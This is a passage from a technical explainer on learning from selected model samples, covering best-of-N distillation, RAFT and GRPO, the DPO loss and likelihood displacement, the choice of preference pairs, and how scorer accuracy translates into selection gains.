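Best-of-N requires generating N answers for each training example, so the practical version distils best-of-2 repeatedly. Best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 generator is equivalent to best-of-4, and M repetitions are equivalent to best-of-2^M. For each prompt, a slowly updated copy of the generator writes two answers and the current generator writes one. The current generator is trained to imitate the better of the two, and to make its own answer less likely if that answer scores below both. The method therefore combines imitation with online reinforcement learning, which is the part of the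 update that uses a rejected sample. Google used it to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

### What do the rejected samples add?

Plain imitation discards every wrong answer, even though generating it took compute. To find out how much this hurts training, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT with online methods on maths problems, using an answer checker as the scorer. Each iteration sampled four answers to each of 1,024 prompts.

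They also built a variant called RAFT++, which still learns only from correct answers but restores the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. It clips that ratio so that a token is no longer reinforced once its probability has risen 20% since sampling. In the table, Reinforce is a plain policy gradient with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Scores are average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

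| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

GRPO beat RAFT++ by only 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other, and both methods resampled equally often. This suggests that the gap Chaudhry found between selection and GRPO on counting problems came more from GRPO's fresher samples than from its use of wrong answers, though the tasks and models differ.

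RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and then fell behind. Its entropy also dropped much faster, and Xiong and colleagues argue that wrong answers help keep the generator exploring. Some of the drop may come from prompts that the generator always gets right. RAFT++ raises the probability of every sampled answer to such a prompt, while GRPO gives them all a weight of zero because they all score the same. The clipping rule also contributed to the drop. When the researchers let token probabilities rise by up to 28% instead of 20% on the Llama model, entropy stabilised and RAFT++ did better late in training, even though it still didn't train on wrong answers.

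Wrong answers can also do harm. In experiments that removed parts of Reinforce's training data one at a time, dropping prompts on which all four answers were wrong improved training reward the most. Dropping prompts with only correct answers helped little, as did dividing the rewards by their spread. GRPO and selection with a verifier both ignore all-wrong prompts automatically, so imitation already has much of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce.

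Chen and colleagues raised pass@256 by training online only on problems where every current sample was wrong. This seems to conflict with the result of Xiong and colleagues, but they measured average reward, and making wrong answers less likely could lower that average while making rare solutions easier to find.

### How much of the gain comes from selection?

Most of these results compare the trained generator with the starting model, so the difference includes any effect that fine-tuning on the generator's own output would have regardless of which answers the scorer picked.

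Gulcehre and colleagues compared training with and without filtering on German-to-English translation. The model trained only on human translations had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Adding its own unfiltered translations raised this to 71.9, and four rounds of filtering and fine-tuning then raised it to 77.8. Filtering accounts for most of the gain, although the filtered model also trained for longer, and the same reward model both selected and graded the translations.

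Chow and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 2B on the best of 16 samples per maths problem and another on all 16. They then measured how often a learned verifier, choosing among several of the model's answers, picked a correct one. Both copies did better than the original model, so at least part of the improvement did not require selection. An online method that trained directly for best-of-N did better than either copy.

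Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, trained models on their own solutions to about 10,000 programming problems, one solution per problem, without checking whether any program worked. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3% for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-Instruct. The share of problems solved within five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points.

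This is consistent with the cancellation argument, which applies to samples from the generator's exact distribution. Zhang and colleagues changed that distribution while sampling by adjusting the temperature T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, and by excluding unlikely tokens (truncation). Truncation is a mild form of selection, but it uses no information about whether the finished program is correct.

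They explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the value after `if n ==`, only one token is right, but many wrong ones keep a little probability. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, several continuations could lead to a working program. A low temperature makes wrong tokens less likely at locks but leads the model to try the same approach every time, while a high temperature varies the approach but makes errors at locks more likely. Training on truncated samples removes the unlikely tokens at locks and leaves several options open at forks, so the model can then use a higher temperature safely. Without this training, changing the temperature moved the model's accuracy only between 41.3% and 43.5%.

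In a stress test, the researchers sampled at a temperature of 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and many others turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. Training on them still raised accuracy to 48.1%. That is the best score from many combinations of checkpoint and temperature, all compared on the benchmark itself, so it is probably somewhat too high, though neighbouring settings scored within one or two points of it.

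Correct programs can hardly explain that gain, and the theory of locks and forks does not fully explain it. A model that fitted those samples perfectly would behave at a temperature of 0.6 exactly as the original does at 1.2. Unless the temperature search missed a good setting for the original, the improvement must come from the ways the trained model differs from a perfect fit.

Correctness still matters. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, the gain from training on filtered code grew roughly linearly as the precision of the training set rose from 25% to 100%. Lambert's control, a second copy of the model trained on randomly chosen answers, separates what the filter adds from the gain that fine-tuning would have produced anyway. Without that control, a developer who had filtered the programs for Qwen3-30B-Instruct could have credited the filter with a 12.9-point gain that the model can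 achieve with no check on correctness.

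## Learning from preferred and dispreferred pairs

Unlike imitation, DPO trains on both samples in a pair. It can make the preferred sample more likely relative to the dispreferred one while making both less likely.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already used. Let π be the generator under training, π_ref a frozen copy of the starting generator, and r the reward. The objective is to maximise

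average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the cost of moving away from the starting point. The generator that maximises it has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would take a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can use this formula directly. It can, however, be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

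Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Replacing π* with the generator under training, and fitting the result to comparisons as one would fit a reward model, gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer y_w and a dispreferred answer y_l:

L = −log σ(m), with m = β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

Here σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the margin m is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. An answer's implicit reward is positive if the answer has become more likely since training began.

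A reward model's scores only determine which answer is preferred and which is dispreferred. They do not appear in this loss, so the pen answers A and D would give the same loss whether their scores differed by 2.8 or by 0.1.

The derivation also assumes noisy comparisons. If raters prefer one answer 73% of the time, the best margin for that pair is 1. A reward model with fixed scores always ranks the same two answers the same way, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. In the selection loop, β alone therefore does not keep the generator near its starting point. How far it moves also depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

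### One update in numbers

The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

Training moves against this gradient. The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the preferred answer, and the second lowers that of the dispreferred one. The factor σ(−m) is the probability, under the implicit rewards, of ranking the dispreferred answer above the preferred one, so pairs that the generator already separates well contribute less to the gradient.

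At the first step, π equals π_ref, so the margin m is zero and σ(−m) is 0.5. With β = 0.1, both terms get a weight of βσ(−m) = 0.05. Suppose the log-probability of A later rises by 2 and that of D falls by 8. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.8, the margin is 1, and the weight drops to 0.027. A pair with a margin of −1 would get a weight of 0.073. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

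An invented model can illustrate a complete update. It answers with one word and has one adjustable internal number, h. Raising h by 1 adds 1 to the logit of "No" (its score before conversion to a probability), adds 2 to that of "Never" and subtracts 1 from that of "Yes". In the training pair, "No" is preferred to "Never", so the bracket equals 1 − 2 = −1. With a weight of 0.05 and a step size of 20, chosen to make the effect visible, the update changes h by 20 × 0.05 × (−1) = −1.

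| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 85% | 67.7% |
| Never (dispreferred) | 10% | 2.9% |
| Yes (in neither role) | 5% | 29.4% |

"No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.644, as intended, but the probability of "No", the preferred word, has fallen by 17 percentage points, while that of its opposite has risen by 24. This happens because one parameter affects all three words. If each word had its own adjustable logit, a DPO update would always raise the probability of the preferred one.

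### When the preferred sample loses probability

Real models behave similarly. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls as the loss falls. They trained small and mid-sized models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

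In their theory, the effect comes from pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, the effect lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the most similar pairs from the data prevented this. The effect is a concern for the selection loop, where both answers come from the same generator and may differ in only a line or two.

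*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states that a single DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins comparisons more often than the current generator implies, and does not update answers that appear in no pair. The second claim cannot hold exactly in a network with shared parameters. In the example above, "Yes" changed the most even though it appeared in no pair.

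A related problem, the squeezing effect, arises when training lowers the probability of an answer that was already very unlikely. Probability then concentrates on the outputs the generator was already most likely to produce, and both answers in the pair can become less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to the updates from dispreferred answers. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), on-policy samples reduce it, because a generator's own bad answers tend to have fairly high probability already. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports falling probabilities for both answers in a 410-million-parameter model and proposes another change to the method to address these problems.

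### Adding a likelihood term

A common remedy is to add the imitation loss for the preferred answer, with a weight α:

L = L_DPO − α log π(y_w | x) / (length of y_w)

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) plotted the losses for a starting generator that gives the preferred answer a probability of 40% and the dispreferred one 10%. The table compares two invented outcomes from that starting point, with one-token answers and β = 0.1.

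| | Preferred | Dispreferred | DPO loss | With likelihood term, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 10% | 0.693 | 1.609 |
| Outcome X | 50% | 5% | 0.648 | 1.342 |
| Outcome Y | 20% | 0.1% | 0.517 | 2.126 |

The DPO loss alone is lower for Y, which halves the probability of the preferred answer but almost eliminates the dispreferred one. With the added term, the loss is lower for X. At α = 0.1, the term would be too weak to change the order, with losses of 0.718 for X and 0.677 for Y.

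*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this term can matter. The researchers trained Llama-2-70b-chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In each round the model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and the researchers sorted these into correct and incorrect by checking the final answer. They formed ten pairs per problem, which left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round after filtering, and used the previous round's model as π_ref. They also added the human-written solution to the correct set so that it would never be empty, which means not all the samples came from the model.

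| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Imitation of the preferred solutions, one round | 65.2% |
| DPO alone, one round | 61.8% |
| DPO with likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% |

Without the likelihood term, the first round lost 11.3 points and did worse than imitation, which did not use the wrong solutions. The log-probability of the preferred solutions fell during training with DPO alone and rose with the term included. Imitating the preferred solutions before running plain DPO did not help, reaching only 60.3%. Doubling the number of pairs in round 1 gave 74.8%, less than a second round gave, so fresh samples also mattered.

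Imitation trained only on correct solutions, but it also raised the probability of incorrect ones, which stayed close to that of the correct ones. Correct and incorrect solutions presumably share much of their wording and layout, and the imitation loss has no term that separates them. This may explain why adding the dispreferred samples improved results by 7.9 points here but by less than one point in Xiong and colleagues' comparison, which also drew new samples throughout training instead of using one fixed batch.

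*Ada-RS* (2026), which trains models to reason at length only when it helps, still adds the likelihood term to DPO on pairs selected by reward. But Cho and colleagues argue that the term can dominate the DPO loss. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, while the likelihood term's weight, α, stays fixed. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the likelihood term's push on the preferred answer is at least ten times as strong as DPO's.

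That calculation leaves out the division by length. For a 200-token solution, the added term in Pang and colleagues' loss has a weight of 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial 0.05. The added term's weight exceeds DPO's only once the margin passes about 2.9.

Cho and colleagues propose a bounded version of DPO instead. In the loss, it replaces the dispreferred answer's probability with the average of its current and starting values, which can't fall below half the starting value. In the example above, this makes X the better outcome without a likelihood term. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 72.7 with DPO, 73.5 with the likelihood term and 74.3 with the bounded loss. On GSM8K, the same three losses gave a 0.5-billion-parameter model scores of 27.5%, 26.9% and 30.0%. The differences are small and come from single runs, but they suggest that the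 large benefit Pang and colleagues found from the likelihood term does not carry over to every setting.

### Which two samples to pair

The conventional preference pair consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of N sampled answers to a prompt. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this choice can produce a worse model as N grows. They tested models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a win rate, corrected for answer length, of 23.8%. DPO on the highest and lowest of 5 samples raised it to 45.2%, but with 400 samples it reached only 42.0%.

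To find a better rule, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 samples per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. They then picked seven answers: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven answers make 21 possible pairings, and they trained each of four models on each pairing, which gave 84 trained models. The best dispreferred answer was usually the one near μ − 2σ. They repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples:

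| Dispreferred answer | Preferred: highest score | Preferred: near μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Near μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Near μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Near μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Near μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Near μ + 2σ | 28.4% | |

Pairs with a small difference in score did worst, and training loss on them stagnated. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss, so Xiao and colleagues attribute its weaker result to overfitting on outliers. They did not test this explanation directly. The lowest of 400 answers may also fail in a way that the generator would almost never repeat, in which case learning to avoid it is of little use.

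The exact position of the dispreferred answer matters less than avoiding the extremes. When the preferred answer was the highest-scoring one, any dispreferred answer between μ − 2σ and μ came within one point of the best result. Xiao and colleagues' practical rule is to use the highest-scoring of all N samples as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the dispreferred one. They describe the latter as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but in a normal distribution the lowest of five lies on average only 1.2σ below the mean. The rule still worked, with win rates mostly rising as N went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100.

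### Quality or contrast?

A larger N improves the preferred sample and also widens its gap from the dispreferred one, so this experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, using a reward model to sort answers from several sources into five tiers. They started all training from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

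When the best answer was always preferred, changing the dispreferred answer from the worst tier to the second-best lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 36.5% to 33.6%. When the worst answer was always dispreferred, improving the preferred answer from the low tier to the best raised the score from 25.8% to 36.5%. This second change also widened the gap between the two answers, so further datasets controlled for the gap. Better preferred answers with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while a wider gap with identical preferred answers added only 0.8 to 1.4.

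Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from the same model and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their preferred answers came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which was about as capable as the model they were training, and their dispreferred answers came from a 1.5-billion-parameter version. DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 preference data, which was built from much stronger models with GPT-4o as judge. Even preferred answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 11.4 points below the model they were training, raised the average by 2.1 points when paired with answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

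A formula from Pan and colleagues helps to explain how weak answers can improve a stronger model. If preferred and dispreferred answers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the generator that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

Suppose a generator gives good answers 80% of the time, while 60% of the preferred answers and 40% of the dispreferred ones are good. Imitating the preferred answers would pull the generator down towards 60%. Under the formula with β = 1, the odds of a good answer instead rise from 4:1 to 9:1, or 90%, provided the two sets of answers differ in no other way. Smaller values of β raise the odds further, although real training stops well short of that optimum.

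The same extrapolation applies to any trait that differs between the pools, useful or not. In one of Geng and colleagues' experiments, a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer was trained to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. It then wrote 81.1 per answer. Training the model to imitate the three-heading answers instead reduced the number to 4.4.

Pan and colleagues conclude from their formula that the preferred samples limit what DPO can achieve, because the optimum is π_w, the distribution of preferred samples, when β = 1 and the dispreferred samples come from the starting generator. This limit depends on both conditions, but developers typically set β to 0.1 or lower.

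They also show that DPO comes close to imitation when the preferred answers are fixed and the dispreferred ones are fresh samples from the current generator. This happens because updates from unselected samples cancel on average, whether training raises or lowers their probability. In their test, continued imitation scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and this form of DPO scored 37.6%. But in the selection loop, a scorer picks the dispreferred samples because they are bad, so their updates no longer cancel on average and can add information.

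The size of the quality gap may explain most of the apparent conflict. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models. Performance rose with the quality difference up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. If Pan and colleagues' pairs were already past that threshold, widening the gap further would have done little. This remains a guess because the two groups measured quality on different scales.

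Studies disagree about whether it helps to use preferred answers that are better than the generator's own. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit once the preferred answers matched the level of the model in training, while Pan and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 score still rose from 30.9% to 36.5% with the move to the top tier of preferred answers. The choice of benchmark may explain part of the difference. Over the same step, Pan and colleagues' GSM8K score rose by only 0.9 points, and AlpacaEval 2 is one of 11 benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average.

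The kind of contrast between the two answers also matters. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. This made the 8-billion-parameter model worse than before training. The probabilities it assigned to both answers fell, and the researchers suspect that DPO was teaching it to avoid answers better than its own.

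*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that the preferred samples did most to move the model towards its final behaviour on the training data, while the dispreferred samples influenced its behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training.

### The generator's own samples or a stronger model's?

A stronger model can supply better preferred answers, but they may be unlike anything the generator would write. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) compared answers from the two sources. For each prompt, it sampled five answers from either the generator or Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored them with the same reward model, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

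Training on the stronger model's samples worked clearly better for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had only been lightly fine-tuned. Two models with more thorough earlier training scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on their own samples, even though the reward model gave those samples lower scores on average.

| Source of the pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|
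| No DPO | 22.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 46.9% | 65.8% |
| The generator itself | 48.1% | 68.4% |
| First few tokens from Qwen, the rest from the generator | 50.6% | 71.9% |

To measure how familiar an answer is to the generator, the researchers compared the probability of each token with that of a typical token the generator would have sampled in its place. A value near 1 means the generator could easily have written the answer. With Gemma as the generator, Gemma's own samples averaged 0.91 and Qwen's samples averaged 0.54.

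The last row shows a compromise in which the stronger model writes the first two, four or eight tokens and the generator completes the answer. For Gemma, this closed most of the gap in reward and left familiarity at 0.90. The researchers tuned the prefix length and learning rate for this method but took the settings for the generator's own samples from earlier work, which may have widened the method's lead.

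A higher reward also doesn't necessarily mean a better answer. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for a specific event and the generator declined, but when given the prefix "A few years ago", it described one in detail. The reward model scored the detailed answer higher, though the event may have been invented.

Including some pairs with the generator's own samples can also help. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs that used these samples as dispreferred answers. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred answers were high quality, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were low quality.

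Failures from a smaller model can be better dispreferred samples than the generator's own failures. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate GPT-4o's correct programs, then ran DPO with more of GPT-4o's programs as the preferred answers. They varied only the source of the dispreferred programs, all of which failed at least one unit test. For a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when they replaced failures from a model of the same size with failures from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Smaller models supplied better dispreferred programs at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

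Cai and colleagues suggest that the larger models' failures were often nearly correct, so they offered little contrast with a correct program. Within each source, dispreferred programs also worked better when the generator assigned them a lower probability. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that on-policy dispreferred samples are safer because the generator already assigns them a fairly high probability. Even after the researchers matched failed programs to the wrong prompts and shuffled their tokens, those programs still worked better than gibberish, so part of the benefit did not come from specific mistakes. Because every preferred program came from GPT-4o, the experiment does not show whether a smaller model's failures would also help a generator whose preferred samples are its own.

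## What it means for a scorer to be accurate

In the pen example, the reward model ranked the answers A, C, B, D, although A and B are correct and C and D are wrong. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The reward model gets three of them right (A over C, A over D and B over D), so its accuracy is 75%. Yet best-of-N selection picks a correct answer every time A is among the samples. Researchers use "accuracy" for at least four measures, and they can disagree about the same scorer:

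- Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of answer pairs that the scorer ranks correctly. Other models usually wrote the answers.
- Accuracy on the generator's own samples is the same share, for pairs of answers that the generator wrote to one prompt.
- Top-1 accuracy is how often the scorer gives its highest score to the best of N samples.
- Accuracy at the top is pairwise accuracy among the highest-scoring samples only.

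All four depend only on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. A verifier only sorts samples into accepted and rejected, so its precision is the more useful figure.

### From pairwise accuracy to improvement

The simplest case is a choice between two samples. Suppose the better one exceeds the other by d in true quality, and the scorer picks it with probability a. A random pick gets the midpoint of the two on average, and a perfect scorer gains d/2 over that. The imperfect scorer gains d/2 with probability a and loses d/2 otherwise:

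gain = a·d/2 − (1 − a)·d/2 = (2a − 1)·d/2

If the scorer's accuracy a is the same for every pair, however large or small the difference in quality, the average gain is 2a − 1 times that of a perfect scorer. An accuracy of 60% then gives 20% of the perfect scorer's gain, 75% gives half, and 90% gives 80%. The factor 2a − 1 is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, which is called Kendall's tau.

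When accuracy varies with d, each pair counts in proportion to its d. In an invented example, half of all pairs differ by 1 point and half by 9. The table shows how the share of the possible gain that a scorer captures depends on which pairs it ranks wrongly.

| Pairwise accuracy | Errors spread evenly | Errors only on close pairs | Errors only on wide pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 84% | −44% |
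| 75% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 96% | 64% |

A scorer that is right on only 60% of pairs can therefore select better than one that is right on 90%.

In practice, scorers tend to make their errors on pairs of answers that are close in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 compared answers two at a time, and its accuracy rose from 66.3% on small differences in quality to 94.1% on large ones. Counting a tie as half right, GPT-5 was right on 80.6% of 7,000 pairs, and the reported share of the possible gain was 61.2%. That share is exactly 2a − 1 for an accuracy a of 80.6%, which suggests the calculation gave every pair equal weight. Weighting pairs by their difference in quality should give a higher figure.

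In a standard statistical model, the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Landesberg shows that the share of the possible gain captured then equals ρ, the correlation between score and quality among answers to the same prompt, for any N. If a is the scorer's accuracy, ρ = sin(π(a − ½)), so scorers with accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% capture 31%, 71% and 95% of the possible gain. These figures are higher than 20%, 50% and 80% because noise mostly reverses the order of pairs of answers that are close in quality.

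### Benchmark pairs and the generator's own samples

A benchmark can overstate how well a scorer selects answers, because its comparisons may be easier than those the scorer faces in selection. Landesberg had GPT-5 mark four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. For each prompt, three answers came from one 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a larger version. Across all answers, the marks correlated at 0.47 with the reference ratings. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, because most of the variation in both sets of ratings was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

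When GPT-5 selected the best of four answers, it captured 21% of the possible gain and found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick. It gave equal scores to two-thirds of the answer pairs. Excluding ties, its pairwise accuracy was 67.6%. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised this to 88.2%, though GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four apart.

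In a small pilot that was closer to the selection loop, one generator wrote all four answers to each of 24 prompts. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had an overall correlation of 0.70 with the reference ratings but captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. The 2.2% is a very rough estimate because there were so few prompts.

A scorer's benchmark accuracy can even fall while its selections improve. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built scorers for image captions by training a small layer on top of a frozen vision-language model. The first versions learned to prefer a real caption to an altered copy, such as one that changed "red fence" to "blue fence". Using these scorers to pick the best of 16 captions did not reduce how often captions mentioned objects missing from the picture.

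The researchers then retrained the layer on 3,462 pairs of the generator's own outputs, one right and one wrong according to an automatic check. Selecting captions with the retrained layer cut the rate of errors detected by the check by 5.1 percentage points compared with the generator's default captions. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, was 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two of the earlier scorers. The same check supplied the training labels and measured the result, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of caption error.

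The better labels did not clearly help training either. After one round of DPO on the generator's own captions, the error rate fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with verified pairs and to 41.2% with random pairs.

Benchmark scores can help predict how well a reward model selects samples. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' scores on its benchmark and their results in best-of-N sampling. But this correlation describes a group of reward models, and two models with the same score can still select very differently.

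### Two scorers with equal accuracy

A simple example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose we rank all of a generator's answers to a prompt by true quality and give each its percentile, so that a random sample averages 50. Two scorers both score every answer in the top half above every answer in the bottom half. The first orders the bottom half correctly but reverses the top half, so it gives its highest score to an answer just above the median. The second reverses the bottom half but orders the top half correctly, so it gives its highest score to the best answer.

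Each scorer misranks a pair only when both answers fall in the half it reverses. This happens a quarter of the time, so both scorers have a pairwise accuracy of 75%. The table gives the average percentile of the answer that best-of-N selects.

| N | Perfect scorer | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 78.1 |
| 8 | 88.9 | 60.9 | 88.7 |
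| 64 | 98.5 | 51.5 | 98.5 |

With two samples, the scorers are equally good. With eight, the one that reverses the bottom half finds the best sample 99.6% of the time, because it fails only if all eight come from that half. The one that reverses the top half finds it 3.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. Its selections also get worse as N grows beyond four, even though their scores keep rising. This is overoptimization, and it can't be predicted from pairwise accuracy, which is 75% for both scorers.

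The difference also affects preference pairs. Suppose a developer pairs the highest-scored of eight samples with the lowest-scored. With a scorer that reverses the top half, the preferred and rejected answers average percentiles of 60.9 and 11.3. With one that reverses the bottom half, they average 88.7 and 39.1, and the gap is 49.6 points in both cases. Pan and colleagues found that DPO improved when the preferred answers were better and the gap was similar, so the scorer that reverses the bottom half would probably train the better generator here too.

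### Errors among the highest scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, proved a similar result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Their theorem rests on four premises:

1. The score is a function f of true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score.
2. The true quality of the starting generator's answers to a prompt is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
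3. The scores are spread in the same way, so the scorer may shuffle the ranking but does not stretch or compress it.
4. Training reaches the exact optimum, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales.

Under the third premise, every scorer produces the same distribution of scores, so the trained generator moves the same KL divergence from its starting point whichever scorer the developer uses. Only the quality behind each score can differ. Let f⁻¹(u) be the true quality of an answer with score u. The trained generator's average quality is

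∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The weight e^(u/β) grows exponentially with the score, so at β = 0.1 the trained generator takes 63% of its answers from the top tenth of scores and less than 1% from the bottom half. The scorer that reverses the order of the top half gives an average quality of 0.595, and the one that reverses the bottom half gives 0.898, compared with 0.900 for a perfect scorer. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a scorer that ranks the top 10% correctly can misrank most answers and still come close to the best possible result, provided the generator moves moderately far from its starting point.

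The second and third premises amount to measuring quality and score as percentiles. This suits best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. Best-of-N doesn't need the fourth premise either, because its own weights, N·u^(N−1), where u is the score's percentile as a fraction, also favour high scores. With N = 8, 57% of the selected answers come from the top tenth of scores.

The first premise is the least realistic. It excludes random noise and reward models that prefer the longer of two equally good answers.

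The "high-reward region" in the theorem means the answers with high scores, rather than those with high true quality. The weight depends on the score, so a bad answer with a high score does as much damage as a reversal among good answers. Suppose a scorer gives its top scores to the worst 5% of answers and ranks everything else correctly. It ranks 90.5% of pairs correctly, but best-of-8 selects one of those bad answers 34% of the time. Reversing the bottom half was harmless only because every answer in it still scored below the good ones.

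Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method. Their scorer was a rubric, a weighted checklist that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt, and an answer's score was the weighted share of items it met. To refine a rubric, they showed GPT-4.1 two answers and had it add or rewrite items to distinguish between them. The answers came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and in the last version from 16 leading models.

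They measured each rubric's accuracy on pairs from Qwen3-8B, which is stronger than the generator, and on pairs from the untrained generator. The last column shows how often the trained generator's answers to health questions beat Qwen3-8B's.

| Rubric refined with | Accuracy, stronger model's pairs | Accuracy, untrained generator's pairs | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
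| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

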